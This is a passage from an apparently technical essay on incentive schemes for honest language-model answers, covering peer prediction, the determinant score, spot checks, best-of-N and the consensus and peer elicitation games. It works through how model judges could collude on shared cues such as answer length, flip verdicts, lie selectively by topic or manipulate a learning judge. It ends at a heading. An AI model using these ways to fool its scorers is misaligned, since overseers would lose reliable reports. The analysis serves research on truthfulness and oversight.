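*Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* tested the two parts separately in an experiment with people. Participants said which brand names and scientific terms they recognised, and a third of the items did not exist. People who claimed to recognise the invented items received low truth serum scores, so the score distinguished good answers from bad. Participants who were paid by their scores also made fewer such claims, so the payment changed behaviour. The first result could have been the same even if nobody had cared about the money.

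*Surrogate Scoring Rules* (Liu, Wang and Chen, 2020) also treats measuring the quality of information and giving an incentive for honesty as two properties, and sets out to achieve both. Its method scores each forecaster against another forecaster's report in place of the real outcome, and corrects for that report's estimated error rate. On average, each forecaster gets the same squared-error score as she would have against the real outcome.

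Comparing different judges requires stronger conditions than comparing two versions of the same judge's reports. With two judges, the determinant is the same for both, so a low score doesn't show which one reported badly. Kong proves that with at least three informative judges, the difference between two judges' expected payments is proportional to the difference in how closely their reports track the truth. The result requires the judges' errors to be independent given the correct answer.

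Even then, the score ranks judges by how informative they are, not by how honest they are. Suppose half of the answers are correct. A judge that always knows the right verdict but lies about a random tenth of the answers has a determinant of 0.20 with the truth. An honest judge that is right 80% of the time has 0.15, so the liar gets the higher payment. A model that lies about one verdict in a hundred loses only 2% of its determinant.

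### When a worse report scores higher

The algebra assumes that a judge makes its report from its private verdict, with any randomness independent of the other judge. That assumption fails if both judges can see something else, such as the length of an answer. The determinant of 0.15 could have come from two judges who are each right about 89% of the time and err independently. It could equally have come from two judges whose verdicts are unrelated to correctness but who both tend to approve long answers. If both say "correct" exactly when an answer is longer than average, and half of the answers are, the determinant rises to 0.25, the highest possible value. If one judge uses length alone, the other gets its best score by doing the same, however good its own judgement is.

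Language models trained on similar data plausibly share many such cues, as well as misconceptions. Kong also assumes that each participant applies the same reporting rule to every question, which is reasonable for people who receive similar questions in random order. A model that reads the questions could violate this assumption by being honest about most topics and lying about one.

In *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models*, Lu, Xu and colleagues propose a partial remedy for reviews of scientific papers, which is to show the expert the paper's abstract before it makes its predictions. A review that only repeats the abstract then doesn't improve the forecast, so the repetition earns nothing. This removes one shared cue, but the judges may share others that the designer has not thought of.

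The log-probability score can also fail when the expert's probabilities are wrong. Suppose the expert thinks that the two judges agree 99% of the time, but they agree only 80% of the time. An honest verdict then earns 0.8 ln(0.99/0.5) + 0.2 ln(0.01/0.5), or −0.24 on average. An evasive answer, from which the expert infers nothing, earns 0, so this garbling of the honest verdict scores higher than the verdict itself.

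Lu and colleagues prove a limit on this damage. If the expert's forecasts are within ε of the true probabilities, measured by relative entropy, then an honest report beats an uninformative one by at least the mutual information minus ε. In the example, the mutual information is 0.19 and ε is 0.43, so the bound allows an honest report to score 0.24 below an uninformative one, which is exactly what happens. The bound guarantees that honesty scores higher only if the expert's error is smaller than the mutual information, and for long texts nobody knows the true probabilities needed to measure that error.

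Reversible lies are the remaining problem. A judge that flips every verdict gets the full determinant score, because anyone who knows the verdicts are flipped can recover the honest ones. With four possible answers, there are 23 ways to relabel them reversibly. An expert that takes reports at face value would penalise flipping heavily, as the last row of the table shows, but one that has learned how the answers are relabelled would not. Qiu and colleagues show their expert the source's and the target's answers to three earlier questions to help it predict the target's answer. A capable expert might learn from these earlier answers that one participant reports the opposite of the other.

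Liu and colleagues show that a designer asking yes-or-no questions needs a little outside information to tell a group of honest forecasters from a group that has inverted every forecast. The designer has to know only whether the true answer is "yes" more than half of the time.

### The theorems for language models

Qiu and colleagues' Theorem 1 assumes that each participant has a personal answer that only it knows, and that all participants and experts have the same correct beliefs (the shared prior) about how these answers are jointly distributed. Under these assumptions, if participants and experts receive their scores as payoffs, it is a Bayesian Nash equilibrium for participants to give their personal answers and for experts to report the probabilities they actually believe. (A Bayesian Nash equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium among players with private information, each maximising its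 expected payoff.) Honesty here means reporting one's own answer, even if it is wrong, whereas in the debate theorems it meant being correct.

The proof uses the facts above. The expert maximises its own score by reporting honestly, because the logarithmic rule is strictly proper. When the expert is honest, a participant's expected payoff is the sum of the mutual information between its report and each of the other reports. Any change to its report can only lower that sum.

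Theorem 1 also includes the claim that no other equilibrium gives any agent a higher expected payoff. The proof establishes this for participants, but the claim is false for experts. If all participants always gave the same answer, the expert could predict it with certainty and would score 0, the maximum. With the two honest judges, it scores −1.19 on average. An expert that pursued its score would therefore prefer participants who say nothing useful. That doesn't matter while the expert is a frozen model, but it could if developers trained it on its score, which Qiu and colleagues suggest as a future option.

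They call the shared prior unrealistic, since different developers may train their models on different data. Theorem 2 replaces it with a large and varied pool. Participants and experts draw their priors independently from the same population, and two constants limit how far the priors can go: I₀ limits how strongly one participant's answer can bear on another's, and L₀ limits how much two priors can disagree about the probability of an answer. A small change to the score averages the experts' probabilities before taking logarithms. Honesty is then an approximate equilibrium, in which nobody can gain more than ε by deviating, with probability at least 1 − δ, if the numbers of participants and experts are both at least

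(16(I₀ + L₀)/ε) × log((I₀ + L₀)/ε + |A|/δ),

where |A| is the number of possible answers.

Qiu and colleagues give the example of a question with four options, where everyone always considers each option at least 1% likely. Both constants could then be as high as 4.6. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 7,500 participants and the same number of experts. Smaller pools may well be enough, since the condition is sufficient but not necessary. But the theorem gives no guarantee for the pool of four participants and one expert used in their training experiment. Neither theorem covers participants who collude.

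Qiu and colleagues give two ways a model could come to behave like the agents in these theorems. One is training on the score. Honest policies are then a local optimum, so training that starts near honesty is not pushed away from it. But a shared code and a constant answer are also equilibria, so the result may depend on where training starts.

The other possibility is that the model works out at run time which answer will score best. It then needs information about the scoring rule, a goal of scoring well and, under some rules, an estimate of how the other participants behave. Under the log-probability score, honesty is its best choice if the others are honest and the expert's probabilities are accurate. Under the determinant score, it doesn't need to predict the others, because honesty is a best response to whatever they do, as long as they share no cue with it.

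A frozen model that someone has only prompted to answer questions may take neither route. The theorems then give no reason to expect it to be honest, and what remains is the algebra about garbled reports. (Later sections cover experiments that score such models, peer elicitation games, which adjust how models answer without changing their weights, and training on the score.)

### Uninformative equilibria and spot checks

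Every peer prediction method has equilibria in which the reports are useless. If nobody else's report depends on what they privately observed, an agent gains nothing by observing carefully. Newer methods, including Kong's, give agents at least as high a score in the honest equilibrium as in any other.

Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, show that such results depend on each agent having only one signal about each item. In their main example, students mark each other's essays, and each student can either read an essay carefully or glance at its length and formatting. The designer doesn't know the distribution of either signal and sees only the reports, so the scoring rule can't distinguish careful marks from marks based on a glance. Gao and colleagues prove that for any such rule, the honest equilibrium is in some situations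 not the best one for everyone. When careful reading takes effort and glancing doesn't, there are situations in which every student prefers the equilibrium where they all glance. Liu and colleagues agree that, without access to the truth, no mechanism can guarantee honest forecasts if agents have side information they can coordinate on.

Teachers can usually mark a few essays themselves. Gao and colleagues compare two ways of using these spot checks. One adds them to a peer prediction method, and the other uses them alone. In the second, a student whose mark the teacher checks earns points for agreeing with the teacher, and everyone else gets a fixed number of points. No student's reward then depends on what the other students do, so careful and honest marking can be a dominant strategy.

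This simpler scheme also needs no more checks than the combination, and often fewer. Suppose the effort of careful marking is as bad for a student as losing 1 point, and careful marking earns her 10 points more than a glance if the teacher checks. With a fixed reward for unchecked essays, careful marking is worthwhile if the teacher checks more than 10% of them. Suppose instead that peer prediction sets the reward for unchecked essays, and that her classmates all mark by length. She then agrees with them less if she marks carefully. If this lowers her reward by 3 points whenever the teacher doesn't check, the teacher has to check more than about 31% of essays to make careful marking worthwhile. Gao and colleagues prove that, under a simple condition, making honesty the best equilibrium for everyone with peer prediction takes at least as many checks as making honesty a dominant strategy without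 it. All the general-purpose methods they knew of meet this condition. Kong's method is more recent, but the example of the judges who both went by length shows that it has the same weakness.

Spot checks still motivate only students who want the points. If a frozen model doesn't want points, the checks can still help a developer choose among models. Agreement with a trusted answer measures accuracy directly, so a cue that two models share raises their scores only if it also predicts the right answer, and a flipped verdict counts as an error.

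## When learning or selection can replace deliberate optimisation

Players can reach an equilibrium without calculating anything. They may have learned by trial and error which strategies give high payoffs, or a selection process may have removed the players who did badly. Developers both train and select language models, so either process could in principle make an incentive guarantee apply to a model that never calculates its payoff.

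### Equilibrium as a population average

In his 1950 dissertation, John Nash described players who needn't know the whole game or be able to reason about it, but who gather experience of which strategies do well. Bernergård and Wärneryd (2011) quote this passage on "mass-action" at length in *Finite-Population “Mass-Action” and Evolutionary Stability*. Each position in the game has a population of people, and chance picks one from each population to play. If the share of people using each strategy is stable, the shares form an equilibrium. An equilibrium in which a player randomises between two options can then describe a population in which some people always choose one option and the rest always choose the other.

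Nash expected this to hold only approximately, and in a finite population it can fail. Suppose two players each get 1 if they choose the same one of two options, and 0 otherwise. Choosing at random with equal probability is an equilibrium. But in a population of ten where five people choose one option and five choose the other, each person meets someone with the same choice with probability 4/9 and someone with the other choice with probability 5/9, because nobody can meet themselves. Any one person would therefore gain by switching. Bernergård and Wärneryd show that no finite population, however large, can sustain this equilibrium.

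Nash's passage doesn't explain how the shares become stable. One model of the process is the replicator dynamic, in which a strategy's share of a population grows at a rate proportional to the difference between its payoff and the population's average. Biologists use it to model reproduction, but it can also describe people copying whoever does well. In the game of stags and hares, for example, stag hunting spreads to everyone if more than half of the population initially hunts stags, because its payoff is then higher than that of hunting hares, and dies out if less than half does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory*, theorists soon found that the evolutionary approach had difficulties much like the old problem of choosing between equilibria.

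The same process can eliminate honesty from peer prediction. On Miller and colleagues' review site, suppose some buyers are honest and the rest always report a good experience. Honest buyers score 0.024 more on average than the others when the next buyer is honest, but 0.099 less when the next buyer is not. Honesty therefore spreads only if more than about 80% of buyers are honest at the start.

### Survivors that look like maximisers

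Economists have used selection to defend the assumption that firms maximise profit. Armen Alchian argued in 1950 that firms face too much uncertainty to know which action will maximise profit, but that under competition the firms that make a profit survive, whether through foresight or luck, and others imitate them. Milton Friedman argued in 1953 that economists may treat firms as if they maximised profit, because firms that behaved very differently would be unlikely to survive.

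The argument holds only if some firm has found a nearly optimal way of doing business, since competition can't preserve a practice nobody has tried. Firms must also stick to their habits for long enough, in stable enough conditions, for last year's profits to predict next year's. Competition must be strict too. As Alchian noted, a firm can survive without making the largest possible profit, as long as it makes some profit, so a firm with weak rivals can go on wasting money.

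Even strict competition may not select for the highest payoff, because it rewards doing better than rivals. Suppose two firms make the same product at no cost and sell it at a price of 12 minus their total output. In the Nash equilibrium, each makes 4 units, the price is 4 and each earns 16. If one firm raises its output to 6, the price falls to 2 and it earns 12, which is less than before but more than its rival's 8. If investors then close the less profitable firm and replace it with a copy of the other, both firms will make 6 units and earn nothing.

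This can happen when a developer keeps the best scorers in a game where a player can lower a rival's score by more than it lowers its own. It can't happen in a two-player zero-sum game such as debate, because one player's loss is an equal gain for the other.

### Traders who bid at random

Gode and Sunder (1993), in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, studied markets without learning or selection. Ladley (2012), in *Zero intelligence in economics and finance*, describes each market as a double auction with twelve traders, in which buyers and sellers both named prices and a trade took place whenever a bid met an offer. Buyers had a private value for each unit they could buy, and sellers had a private cost for each unit they could sell.

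Gode and Sunder compared markets where the traders were graduate business students with markets where they were programs that named random prices between 1 and 200. One kind of program could make losing trades, while the other never bid above its value or offered to sell below its cost. The students and the programs that avoided losses achieved close to 99% of the possible gains from trade, and the other programs achieved about 90%.

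Sunder (2022), in *The Importance of Structural Rationality*, recalls that he and Gode spent months looking for a bug behind the result. A simple case shows why random bids can work. Suppose a buyer values a unit at 1, a seller can supply it at no cost, and each names a random price between 0 and 1. The bid is at least as high as the offer half the time. With only one try, they miss half of the possible gains on average, but with five tries they fail to trade only one time in 32. A buyer who values the unit less may get it first, but she tends to bid less, and the loss is small if her value is nearly as high. In Sunder's model, repeated bidding guarantees an expected efficiency of at least 81%.

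Gode and Sunder concluded that the efficiency comes largely from the structure of the auction, "independent of traders' motivation, intelligence, or learning". In *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, Gjerstad and Shachat object that the rule against losing trades, which Gode and Sunder call a budget constraint, is not part of the market. A buyer may well have more money than she thinks the unit is worth, and the organisers don't know what it is worth to her. A trader who refuses every loss is already pursuing a payoff, though crudely. Gjerstad and Shachat also dispute the claim that prices converge to equilibrium. The typical standard deviation of prices within a trading period was 8.53 for the programs and 1.70 for people. Cliff and Bruten show in *Zero is Not Enough* that even the average price can miss the equilibrium if supply and demand are asymmetric.

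Gode and Sunder had each trade cancel all outstanding bids and offers, so the programs drew new ones. They presented this rule as a simplification, but the result also depends on it. LiCalzi, Milone and Pellizzari (2011), in *Allocative Efficiency and Traders’ Protection Under Zero Intelligence Behavior*, simulated 200 traders and found a mean efficiency of 91% with the rule and 50% without it. *Zero-Intelligence Trading without Resampling* adds that learning greatly improves efficiency when old bids stay in place, but slightly reduces it when traders draw new ones. The traders' abilities therefore matter less when the rules give them many chances to make up for a bad bid.

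Li and colleagues' debate protocol similarly uses repetition to make up for the sceptic's random picks. Peer prediction can't work this way, because its purpose is to get the reports themselves, and a random report is useless to whoever asked for it. A market can still allocate goods well even though each random bid reveals little about what the bidder thinks the good is worth.

### What learners reach

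A learner responds to payoffs without working out its best strategy in advance. A common measure of its performance is regret, which is how much more it would have earned by using the best single strategy in every round, given what the others actually did. A learning rule has no regret if the average regret per round falls to zero or below as the game goes on. Simple rules can achieve this, such as multiplicative weights, which keeps a running total of what each strategy would have earned and chooses strategies with higher totals more often.

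If no player has regret in the long run, the record of play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium. This is a probability distribution over combinations of strategies in which no player could gain by committing in advance to one fixed strategy while the others carried on as before. This convergence follows because a player's gain from such a commitment, measured on the record of play, equals its average regret.

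A coarse correlated equilibrium can include bad choices. Suppose two friends each earn 1 on any day they meet, and each can go to the station or the museum, on foot or by taxi. The taxi costs 0.1 and is no better than walking. If they take taxis to the station on odd days and to the museum on even days, each averages 0.9. A friend who instead walked to the same place every day would average 0.5, because the other is there only half the time. Neither friend has any regret, because no single choice repeated every day would have earned more, yet each would have earned 1 a day by walking to the same meetings.

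Nobody takes the taxi in a Nash equilibrium or a correlated equilibrium. A correlated equilibrium is stricter than a coarse correlated equilibrium, because a player who knows which move it is about to make can't gain by changing it. Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, cite several learning procedures that reach correlated equilibria.

Hart and Mas-Colell also prove that no smooth, deterministic, uncoupled procedure reaches a Nash equilibrium in every game, even if every game under consideration has only one. A procedure is uncoupled if each player's adjustments depend on its own payoffs and everyone's current strategies, but not on the other players' payoffs. Most simple learning rules are uncoupled.

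One of their proofs uses a game in which three players each choose between two options. Player 1 wants to choose differently from player 2, player 2 from player 3, and player 3 from player 1. In the only equilibrium, each player chooses each option with probability 0.5. Suppose player 1 has drifted to 0.55 for one option while the others are still at 0.5. If player 3's payoffs were slightly different, this would be the equilibrium, and player 1 would have to stay where it is. An uncoupled player can't tell the two games apart, so it stays at 0.55 in the original game too. The same is true of the other two players, so none of them corrects its own drift. As a result, if small deviations shrink in some directions, they must grow in others, which makes the equilibrium unstable.

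Players can get around this result by experimenting at random. In *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, Hart and Mas-Colell show that if a game has an equilibrium without randomised strategies, players who experiment and remember the last two rounds can eventually find one with probability 1. But they find it by searching, and searching everything a language model might write could take impossibly long.

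Two-player zero-sum games are easier, because if both players' average regret goes to zero, their average strategies approach a Nash equilibrium. This is encouraging for debate, but the players' current strategies may keep cycling, and a developer deploys a particular model, not an average over its training history.

Potential games are another favourable case. In these games, a single function changes by exactly as much as a player's payoff whenever that player alone changes strategy. If there are finitely many strategies and players take turns making changes that raise their payoffs, the function keeps rising until they reach a Nash equilibrium. Any game that pays all players the same amount is a potential game, including Kong's determinant payment with two judges. The judges may still stop at a bad equilibrium, such as the one where both judge answers by length.

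### Peer prediction with learning agents

In *Peer Prediction for Learning Agents*, Feng, Yu and Chen (2022) ask whether learners would become honest in a peer prediction game. Two agents judge a series of items, giving each item one of two verdicts. An agent gains a point if its verdict matches the other's verdict on the same item, and loses a point if it matches the other's verdict on the previous item. The two honest judges who agree 80% of the time and say "correct" half the time would average 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 points per item.

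Agents can have no regret and still be dishonest. Suppose both agents ignore the items and alternate together between "correct" and "incorrect". Their reports always match on the current item, and neither agent's report ever matches the other's report on the previous item, so each earns 1 per item, the maximum. An agent that switched to constant honesty, or to any other fixed way of reporting, would earn 0 on average, so neither has regret. Feng and colleagues prove that every such mechanism that uses a fixed number of recent reports allows this kind of dishonesty without regret.

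Feng and colleagues prove that two learning agents end up either both reporting honestly or both flipping every verdict, if they choose between four options using only each option's running total. The other two options are to always say "correct" and to always say "incorrect". An agent that always says "correct" gains a point when the other switches to "correct" and loses one when the other switches back, so the total for this option stays between −1 and 1. The totals for honesty and flipping are always equal and opposite. Once both agents have a high total for honesty, each one's honesty raises the other's total for honesty further, and the same is true of flipping.

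This theorem covers multiplicative weights with a fixed learning rate, for example, and it doesn't require agents to understand the game. But each agent must find out what all four options would have earned. The pairs of private verdicts must be independent across items, and the two verdicts on each item must be positively correlated. As an option's lead grows, the agents' probability of choosing it must also approach 1 quickly enough. Feng and colleagues added this last condition after Sergey Alexeev found a problem in the original proof. Their simulations do not test the theorem, because the simulated verdicts were not correlated in the required way.

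The result also depends on the learners having only four options. Suppose a fifth option were to judge answers by their length. Two judges who did this would always agree on the current item and would match the previous one half the time, which earns 0.5 per item, compared with 0.3 for honesty. Learners might then settle on judging by length. A frozen model that answers each question separately, with no record of past scores, is not a learner of this kind.

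### How far best-of-N can move a model

Best-of-N selection needs no learning. Its strength is measurable as the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model. For each output, take the logarithm of how many times likelier selection has made it, and average this over the outputs that selection produces. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives the upper bound

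log N − (N − 1)/N.

For N = 16 this is 2.77 − 0.94, or about 1.84 nats.

The formula follows from ranking the model's outputs by score. Let *u* be the share of the original model's outputs that score below a given output. Any of the N samples can be that output, and it is selected only if the other N − 1 all score lower, so selection multiplies its probability by N*u*^(N−1). Averaging the logarithm of this factor over the selected outputs gives the formula. It is exact when each output is very unlikely and no two have the same score. Otherwise the divergence is smaller. For example, if a model answers "yes" half the time and "no" half the time, the divergence can't exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats, however large N is.

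The factor N*u^(N−1) is never more than N, so selection can't make any output more than N times as likely. If the model gives an honest answer once in a thousand samples, the best of 16 is honest at most 1.6% of the time, even if the score always ranks honest answers highest. It takes about 700 samples to have a 50% chance of including an honest answer. If the model never gives an honest answer, more samples won't help. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) uses the same reasoning, but its bound replaces N with the chance that an output appears at least once among the N samples, divided by its original probability.

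Selection also favours mistakes that score well. Suppose 1% of a model's answers are wrong but get the judge's highest score. With 16 samples, selection picks one of these mistakes 15% of the time, and with 100 samples it does so 63% of the time. Sampling more answers helps only if the judge's scores are accurate for the highest-scoring answers.

Training on the selected outputs can change behaviour more than selection alone, because each round starts from the model trained in the previous one. Five rounds of best-of-16 could in principle make a behaviour about a million times more likely. Training may also produce behaviour that was in none of the samples, because changing a model's weights also affects its answers to other questions.

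### Incentives that a training method hides or reveals

Two training methods can use the same payoff and produce different behaviour. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) distinguishes between incentives that are present, revealed and pursued. An incentive is present if a behaviour would improve performance. It is revealed to a learner if the learner would come to show that behaviour more often than chance, given enough capacity and training. It is pursued if the learner does show the behaviour more often than chance. An incentive that is present but not revealed is hidden.

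Krueger and colleagues tested whether counting only the current round's reward in a learning rule would keep a long-term incentive hidden. In their test, a program plays a prisoners' dilemma against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers its reward by 0.5 now but raises it by 1 in the next round. Always cooperating gives 0 per round, compared with −0.5 for always defecting. A program trained only on the current round's reward should learn to defect, so they counted defection as a pass.

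Programs trained with a basic learning rule passed the test. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. With large populations, the programs often learned to cooperate. The payoff and each program's own learning rule had not changed, but the copying step favoured programs benefiting from their earlier cooperation. This happened even when copying took place after every round, since a program that cooperates now has probably just cooperated. Q-learning, another standard method, led to persistent cooperation in three of five runs without any copying.

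The payoff alone doesn't determine what training will select. Suppose the judge in a debate learns from past debates. A debater then has an incentive to influence what the judge will accept later, even if it loses the current debate by doing so. Training that credits each argument only with the result of its own debate might not teach debaters to act on that incentive. If the developer periodically copied the most successful debaters, this could select for debaters that do act on it, even with the same payoff.

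In a simulated news service, Krueger and colleagues found that population-based training made recommendation programs accurate sooner, but the programs also changed users' interests and the mix of users faster. They tried to hide the incentive again by moving learners between copies of the environment, so that one learner's investment benefited another. This brought cooperation in the prisoners' dilemma down to nearly its original level in most cases, but did not work in the news service.

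## Equilibria computed around models whose weights never change

A frozen model that keeps no record of past scores can't reach an equilibrium by learning, but a separate program can compute one from the model's answers. The program gets probabilities from the model, uses them as the starting strategies in a game, and adjusts its own copies of them. Researchers usually call such a method "training-free" because the model's weights don't change.

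### The consensus game

*The Consensus Game* (Jacob, Shen and colleagues, 2023) starts from the observation that a language model often favours one answer when asked which of several is correct, and another when shown each answer separately and asked whether it is correct. The game turns the first method into a player called the generator and the second into a player called the discriminator. A coin toss determines whether the generator should pick a correct or an incorrect answer from a fixed list. The discriminator sees the answer but not the coin, and guesses how the coin fell. Both players get 1 if the guess is right and 0 if it is wrong.

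Suppose the question is where Barack Obama was born, and the list contains Honolulu and Nairobi. If the generator says "Honolulu" when told to be correct and "Nairobi" when told to be incorrect, and the discriminator interprets the answers that way, both players always get 1. They also always get 1 if they both swap the two names. Neither player could gain by changing alone, so both arrangements are Nash equilibria with the same payoff, which does not depend on where Obama was born.

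Jacob and colleagues therefore penalise each player for moving away from a starting policy derived from the model's own probabilities. The penalty is a weight λ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the player's policy and its starting policy. An algorithm called piKL then updates both players repeatedly. Each update moves a player towards whatever has agreed best with the other player so far, while the penalty pulls it back towards its starting policy.

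### A two-answer question

Suppose the model gives Honolulu a probability of 0.4 and Nairobi 0.6 when asked for a correct answer, and the reverse when asked for an incorrect one. When asked to judge, it calls Honolulu correct with probability 0.9 and Nairobi correct with probability 0.1. Because these probabilities mirror each other, the calculation only needs to track the generator's probability of saying "Honolulu" when told to be correct and the discriminator's probability of calling Honolulu correct.

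The log odds of a probability *p* are ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). After *t* rounds, piKL sets the generator's log odds for Honolulu to

(*D* − 0.5 + λ*L*) / (1/(η*t*) + λ),

where *D* is the discriminator's average probability so far, *L* is the generator's starting log odds and η is a learning rate. The discriminator's rule is the same with the roles exchanged. Jacob and colleagues set λ and η to 0.1 throughout.

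The generator's starting log odds are ln(0.4/0.6), or −0.405. Its first update gives (0.9 − 0.5 − 0.041)/10.1 = 0.036, which is a probability of 0.509. The discriminator's first update gives (0.4 − 0.5 + 0.220)/10.1 = 0.012, or 0.503. Further updates give:

| Updates | Generator says "Honolulu" | Discriminator approves Honolulu |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.400 | 0.900 |
| 1 | 0.509 | 0.503 |
| 2 | 0.508 | 0.509 |
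| 3 | 0.507 | 0.514 |
| 10 | 0.505 | 0.549 |
| 100 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| 5,000 | 0.99 | 0.999 |

The first update moves both players close to even odds, because the term 1/(η*t*) is large at first. As the term shrinks, the starting policies matter more, and the discriminator's strong preference for Honolulu outweighs the generator's weak preference for Nairobi.

If the model's starting probabilities had favoured Nairobi in the same way, the same calculation would have ended with Nairobi at 0.99. Even in the original example, the penalty doesn't remove the false equilibrium. With the same starting policies and λ, there is also an equilibrium in which the generator, when told to be correct, says "Nairobi" with probability 0.992 and the discriminator approves Nairobi with probability 0.94. If either player returned to its starting policy from there, it would lose more from reduced agreement than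 it would gain from a smaller penalty. With two answers, λ has to be above 0.25 to guarantee a single equilibrium for all starting policies. At 0.1, the solver reaches the true answer only because of where it starts.

The theorems that Jacob and colleagues cite for piKL don't change this. One is that the record of play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium, which can include plainly bad choices. Another is that a player's average policy ends up within a divergence of roughly 1/λ from its starting policy. For λ = 0.1 that is 10 nats, enough for an answer that starts with probability 0.00005 to become certain. Jacob and colleagues add that, because this is a potential game, smoothing the penalty slightly would make the players' policies converge to a Nash equilibrium. They left the smoothing out because their runs converged well without it.

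The later paper *Nash Equilibrium Text* (2026) searches for an equilibrium around a masked language model, which fills in blanks in a text, without fine-tuning the model. As with the earlier method, the starting point affected which equilibrium the search reached, and it also affected the quality of the answers. Starting with every word blank often worked well.

### How much the game added

Jacob and colleagues tested the method, which they call equilibrium-ranking, on two LLaMA models from early 2023 that are now out of date. The table shows the percentage of questions that the larger, 13-billion-parameter model answered correctly. MMLU contains exam questions in many subjects, ARC contains school science questions, RACE-High tests reading comprehension, and HHH tests whether a model can identify the more helpful, honest and harmless reply.

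| Benchmark | Most probable answer | Starting generator | Starting discriminator | Equilibrium discriminator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 41.7 | 41.7 | 41.9 | 45.1 |
| ARC-Easy | 71.2 | 73.0 | 65.0 | 76.4 |
| ARC-Challenge | 51.9 | 59.3 | 48.5 | 61.4 |
| RACE-High | 47.9 | 58.9 | 55.1 | 62.8 |
| HHH | 60.2 | 57.9 | 69.2 | 61.1 |

Much of the improvement came from the starting generator, before the game began. Jacob and colleagues build it by comparing how likely each answer is when the prompt asks for a correct answer and when it asks for an incorrect one. An answer that is likely under both prompts, perhaps because its wording is common, loses its advantage. On ARC-Challenge this step alone added 7.4 points, and the equilibrium search added 2.1 more. On HHH the search result was 8 points below the starting discriminator's, although other penalty weights raised it to 70.6.

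In the best-known result, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 58.3% on ARC-Challenge with equilibrium-ranking, ahead of LLaMA-65B at 56.0% and Google's PaLM-540B at 53.0%. But the small model's starting generator already scored 56.5%. On school mathematics problems, where the method chose among 20 sampled solutions, the larger model scored 23.0%, against 22.5% for a simple majority vote. The baselines include the product of the model's two raw probabilities but not the product of the two starting policies, so it is unclear how much of the gain required a game.

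*Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found almost no gain from equilibrium-ranking on newer models. It ran the method on three models with 7 billion parameters each and took a majority vote. The vote scored 77.5% on ARC-Challenge, compared with 77.0% for choosing the most probable answer, and 59.7% on MMLU, compared with 60.0%. Chen and colleagues had no reason to tune equilibrium-ranking because they were promoting a rival method, but Jacob and colleagues hadn't tuned it either.

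### Ruling out collusion

Zhang, Zang and Kainz (2024, *Truth or Deceit?*) proposed the Bayesian Decoding Game to fix the problem of multiple equilibria. A coin toss decides whether the generator is told to be correct or incorrect, and they define collusion as an equilibrium that is unrelated to this instruction. For example, the generator might say "Honolulu" whatever the coin shows, while the discriminator, which they call the verifier, always guesses "correct". Neither can gain by changing strategy alone, so they keep getting a payoff of 1 in only half of the rounds. Zhang and colleagues exclude such cases by requiring a separating equilibrium, in which the generator acts differently under the two instructions.

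This rules out useless answers but not false ones. A generator that outputs "Nairobi" when instructed to answer correctly and "Honolulu" when instructed to answer incorrectly still separates the two instructions perfectly. Zhang and colleagues use this reversal to prove that the game has more than one equilibrium.

Zhang and colleagues then change the payoff so that the players score when they rank all the candidate answers in the same order. Any shared order works, so a question with four candidates has 4! = 24 equilibria. A further term subtracts the largest gap between the two players' probabilities for any answer, but this also rewards agreement. To choose among the orders, Zhang and colleagues again rely on starting policies taken from the model, which they call a "true" prior. They argue in their convergence proof that the gap between the two players shrinks to zero, which could happen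 at any of the 24 orders.

The new game changes the search by having each player respond to the other's latest policy instead of its average over all rounds. In one example, the players agreed within about 100 rounds, compared with 3,000 for the consensus game. A second stage then looks for "specious" answers, whose classification as correct or incorrect changes when a separate measure of clarity is given more weight. With the larger LLaMA model, the Bayesian Decoding Game scored 46.9% on MMLU and 62.2% on ARC-Challenge, slightly above the consensus game, but its 60.3% on RACE-High was 2.5 points below. Zhang, Zang and Kainz (2025) present a similar mechanism in *From Self-Check to Consensus* and criticise debate and self-reflection for often favouring consistency at the expense of accuracy, a risk that a payoff for agreement also carries.

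### Peer elicitation games

Chen and colleagues object that, in the consensus game, the discriminator can get a higher payoff by approving the generator's answer even when it recognises the answer as wrong. Their four-step peer elicitation game instead uses several discriminators and rewards each according to how its verdicts relate to the others', using Kong's determinant score.

1. A generator answers a batch of questions, eight in the main experiments.
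2. Three discriminators, each a different model, give a probability that each answer is correct.
3. A program splits the batch into two groups and computes Kong's payment for each pair of discriminators. A discriminator's payoff is the sum of these payments over its peers. The program then adjusts each discriminator's probabilities by mirror descent, which multiplies the probability of a verdict by a factor that grows with how much that verdict would raise the payoff, and rescales the results to add up to 1. It repeats this ten times.
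4. The majority verdict decides whether the answer counts as correct, and the generator's payoff depends on matching it.

The next table compares the results, in per cent, with the best of four baselines and the best single discriminator before any updates. Each baseline was also a majority vote of the three models.

| Benchmark | Best baseline | Best single discriminator before | Peer elicitation vote |
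|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 88.61 | 90.43 | 91.78 |
| ARC-Challenge | 78.03 | 82.91 | 87.01 |
| MMLU | 59.98 | 62.72 | 70.73 |
| GPQA | 18.08 | 17.41 | 22.54 |

On ARC-Challenge the improvement is 9 points over the best baseline but only 4 over the best discriminator, because two weak models made the baseline votes worse. On MMLU the improvement is 8 points even over the best discriminator.

The GPQA result is not evidence of any ability. GPQA has 448 science questions with four options each, so guessing would get about 112 right, give or take 9. The peer elicitation vote got 101, about what guessing gives. The best baseline got 81, well below guessing, perhaps because the experiment extracted or scored the answers incorrectly. If the scores instead count yes-or-no verdicts on the generator's answers, guessing would have scored 50%.

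### From 57 to 86 per cent

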